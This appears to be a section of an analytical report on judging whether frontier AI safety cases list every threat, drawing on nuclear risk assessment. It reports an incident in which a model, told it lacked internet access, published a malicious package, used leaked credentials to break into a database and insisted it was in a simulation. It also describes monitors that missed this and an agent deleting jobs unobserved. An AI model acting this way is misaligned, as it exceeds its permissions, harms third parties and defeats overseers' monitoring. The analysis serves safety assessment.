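*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a general formula for the value of a second piece of evidence. Let C mean that the list is complete, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two clean results:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second clean result raises confidence that the list is complete. The numerator on the right is 1 because a complete list is certain to pass the second check. The denominator is the probability of a second clean result given the first. If the checks are independent, this probability is 0.83, so confidence rises by a factor of 1.2, from 67% to 80%. If they have the same blind spots, it is 1 and confidence stays at 67%. A second clean result therefore raises confidence only if the second check had a real chance of finding a missing threat.

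Several of the checks available for AI have a lot in common. MIT's Delphi study used the MIT repository's categories and some of the same researchers, so a developer who passes both comparisons has passed little more than one check. The International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the EU Code share a leading figure and several advisers. METR and Anthropic share an intellectual community, and language models share training data. For each of these groups, the true figure after two clean results is probably between 20% and 33%.

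A brainstorming session with fraud investigators and engineers who know the model's permissions is a better complement to a comparison with published lists, because the participants can draw on unpublished knowledge. They should not be told that the list has already passed a check, because they might then search less carefully.

An organiser can measure how much two checks overlap with a seeded-omission test, by recording which deleted threats each check restores. Suppose each check restores 10 of 20 deleted threats. If the checks are independent, about 5 threats should escape both. If 9 escape both, the checks are nearly the same, and two clean results lower the chance of an omission only to 31%.

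Checks like these can't raise confidence in completeness to 99.3%, at least when starting from even odds that the threat list is complete. Even if the checks were fully independent and each detected half of all omissions, eight of them would have to find nothing. No check can find threats that nobody knows enough to think of. If those threats account for one in five material omissions, a 17% chance of an omission remains no matter how many checks find nothing. The rest of the confidence has to come from safeguards that work against unlisted threats.

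### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have long faced the same problem. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list events that could start an accident at a reactor, such as a burst pipe, and calculate how likely each is to lead to core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance distinguishes uncertainty about the assessment's numbers, its models and its completeness.

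Engineers who assess a plant's risks treat known gaps differently from unknown ones. If an assessment leaves out earthquakes, they can add them, use pessimistic assumptions to show that earthquakes would not change the decision, or restrict what the plant's owner uses the assessment for. AI developers could do the same for threats they leave out of scope. Offensive cyber capability has no chapter in Anthropic's August report, although ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls it the heaviest driver of change in the whole document. A pessimistic estimate of cyber risk would have helped readers judge how much the exclusion matters.

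Nobody can calculate the risk of accidents that nobody has imagined, so for these the Commission relies on defence in depth (several independent layers of protection), safety margins, and monitoring of running plants. A containment building, for instance, does much the same job whatever started the accident. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment kept in almost all the radioactive material. But one event can defeat several layers at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami far higher than the plant's design allowed for flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors, and three cores melted.

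Defence in depth carries over to AI fairly well. Developers can limit a model's permissions, isolate its tests from the internet and practise shutting it down, all without knowing which threat they are guarding against. But it is difficult to keep the layers independent. Many of Anthropic's claims would fail together if its models turned out to have strong covert capabilities. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitoring misses some use of AI agents and can be disabled in simple ways.

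Safety margins carry over less well to AI. An engineer can build a vessel to withstand twice the highest expected pressure, but manipulation and sabotage have no quantity comparable to pressure. A developer can still set a numerical margin, for example by keeping the listed risks to a tenth of the acceptable total. That margin would cover many small omitted risks but not one large one.

Another difference from reactors is that a scheming model might look for gaps in its own safety assessment and then choose a route that its developer had not guarded. Unlisted pathways could therefore be more dangerous than one would expect from their number.

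Nuclear power also has a long record to compare with its calculations. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A common target for existing plants is no more than one accident with core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, which would allow two accidents over that time. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone make three, and they damaged five reactors. The comparison is rough, but the record includes every kind of accident, whether or not anyone had listed it. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and the systems change so quickly that experience with one model may be of little use in predicting how the next will behave.

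### Incidents as a test of the list

New incidents can reveal threats that no reviewer imagined. If an incident fits no entry on the threat list, the list is incomplete. The omission is material if a larger version of the incident could cause the kind of harm the safety case addresses.

One such test came from Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. In a cybersecurity evaluation before its release, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the model registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite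 considerable evidence that it wasn't.

None of the eight pathway headings describes this incident. The model did not copy itself to another server, hide inside Anthropic's systems or plant code to help a future model. "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" comes closest, since the model also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. A good test of a match is whether the safeguards listed under the heading would have dealt with the incident. Extra security for the model's weights, one of the safeguards Anthropic listed in February, would have made no difference. Monitoring might have helped, but it applies to almost every pathway, so it doesn't show that this heading fits.

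Anthropic calls the incident a serious case of two known problems, recklessness and biased reasoning, rather than a new kind of misalignment. That may well be right, but a known flaw can still cause harm through an unlisted pathway. In its April update, Anthropic suggested that the most likely cause of a self-exfiltration attempt would be an egregious attempt to work around an obstacle to a task. That is roughly the motive behind the incident, but Anthropic had considered it under a different pathway.

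Fifteen installations are far less than a catastrophe, so the incident doesn't refute Claim 7 by itself. But a malicious package could reach far more systems, and the behaviour recurred in testing. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions separate tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorised actions. The threat needs either its own entry or a declared exclusion with a reference to where Anthropic deals with it.

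Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Yet Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low". If incidents can change the conclusion without changing the argument for it, the argument is probably missing something.

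A period without incidents is weak evidence that the threat list is complete. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the list omits a threat with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance of that omission is still 47%. If the threat's yearly chance were one in a million, the 50% estimate would barely change.

Minor incidents are more informative because they happen more often. If the omitted threat would cause one minor incident a year on average, and the developer would notice every one, a year with no noticed incidents lowers the chance of an omission from 50% to 27%. If the developer would notice only one in ten, the chance falls only to 48%.

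Developers may not notice incidents when they happen. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. ai.rud.is describes another case, in which an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. A developer who cites a period with no observed incidents as evidence should therefore say how much activity it monitored and how many of the known incidents its monitors would have caught.
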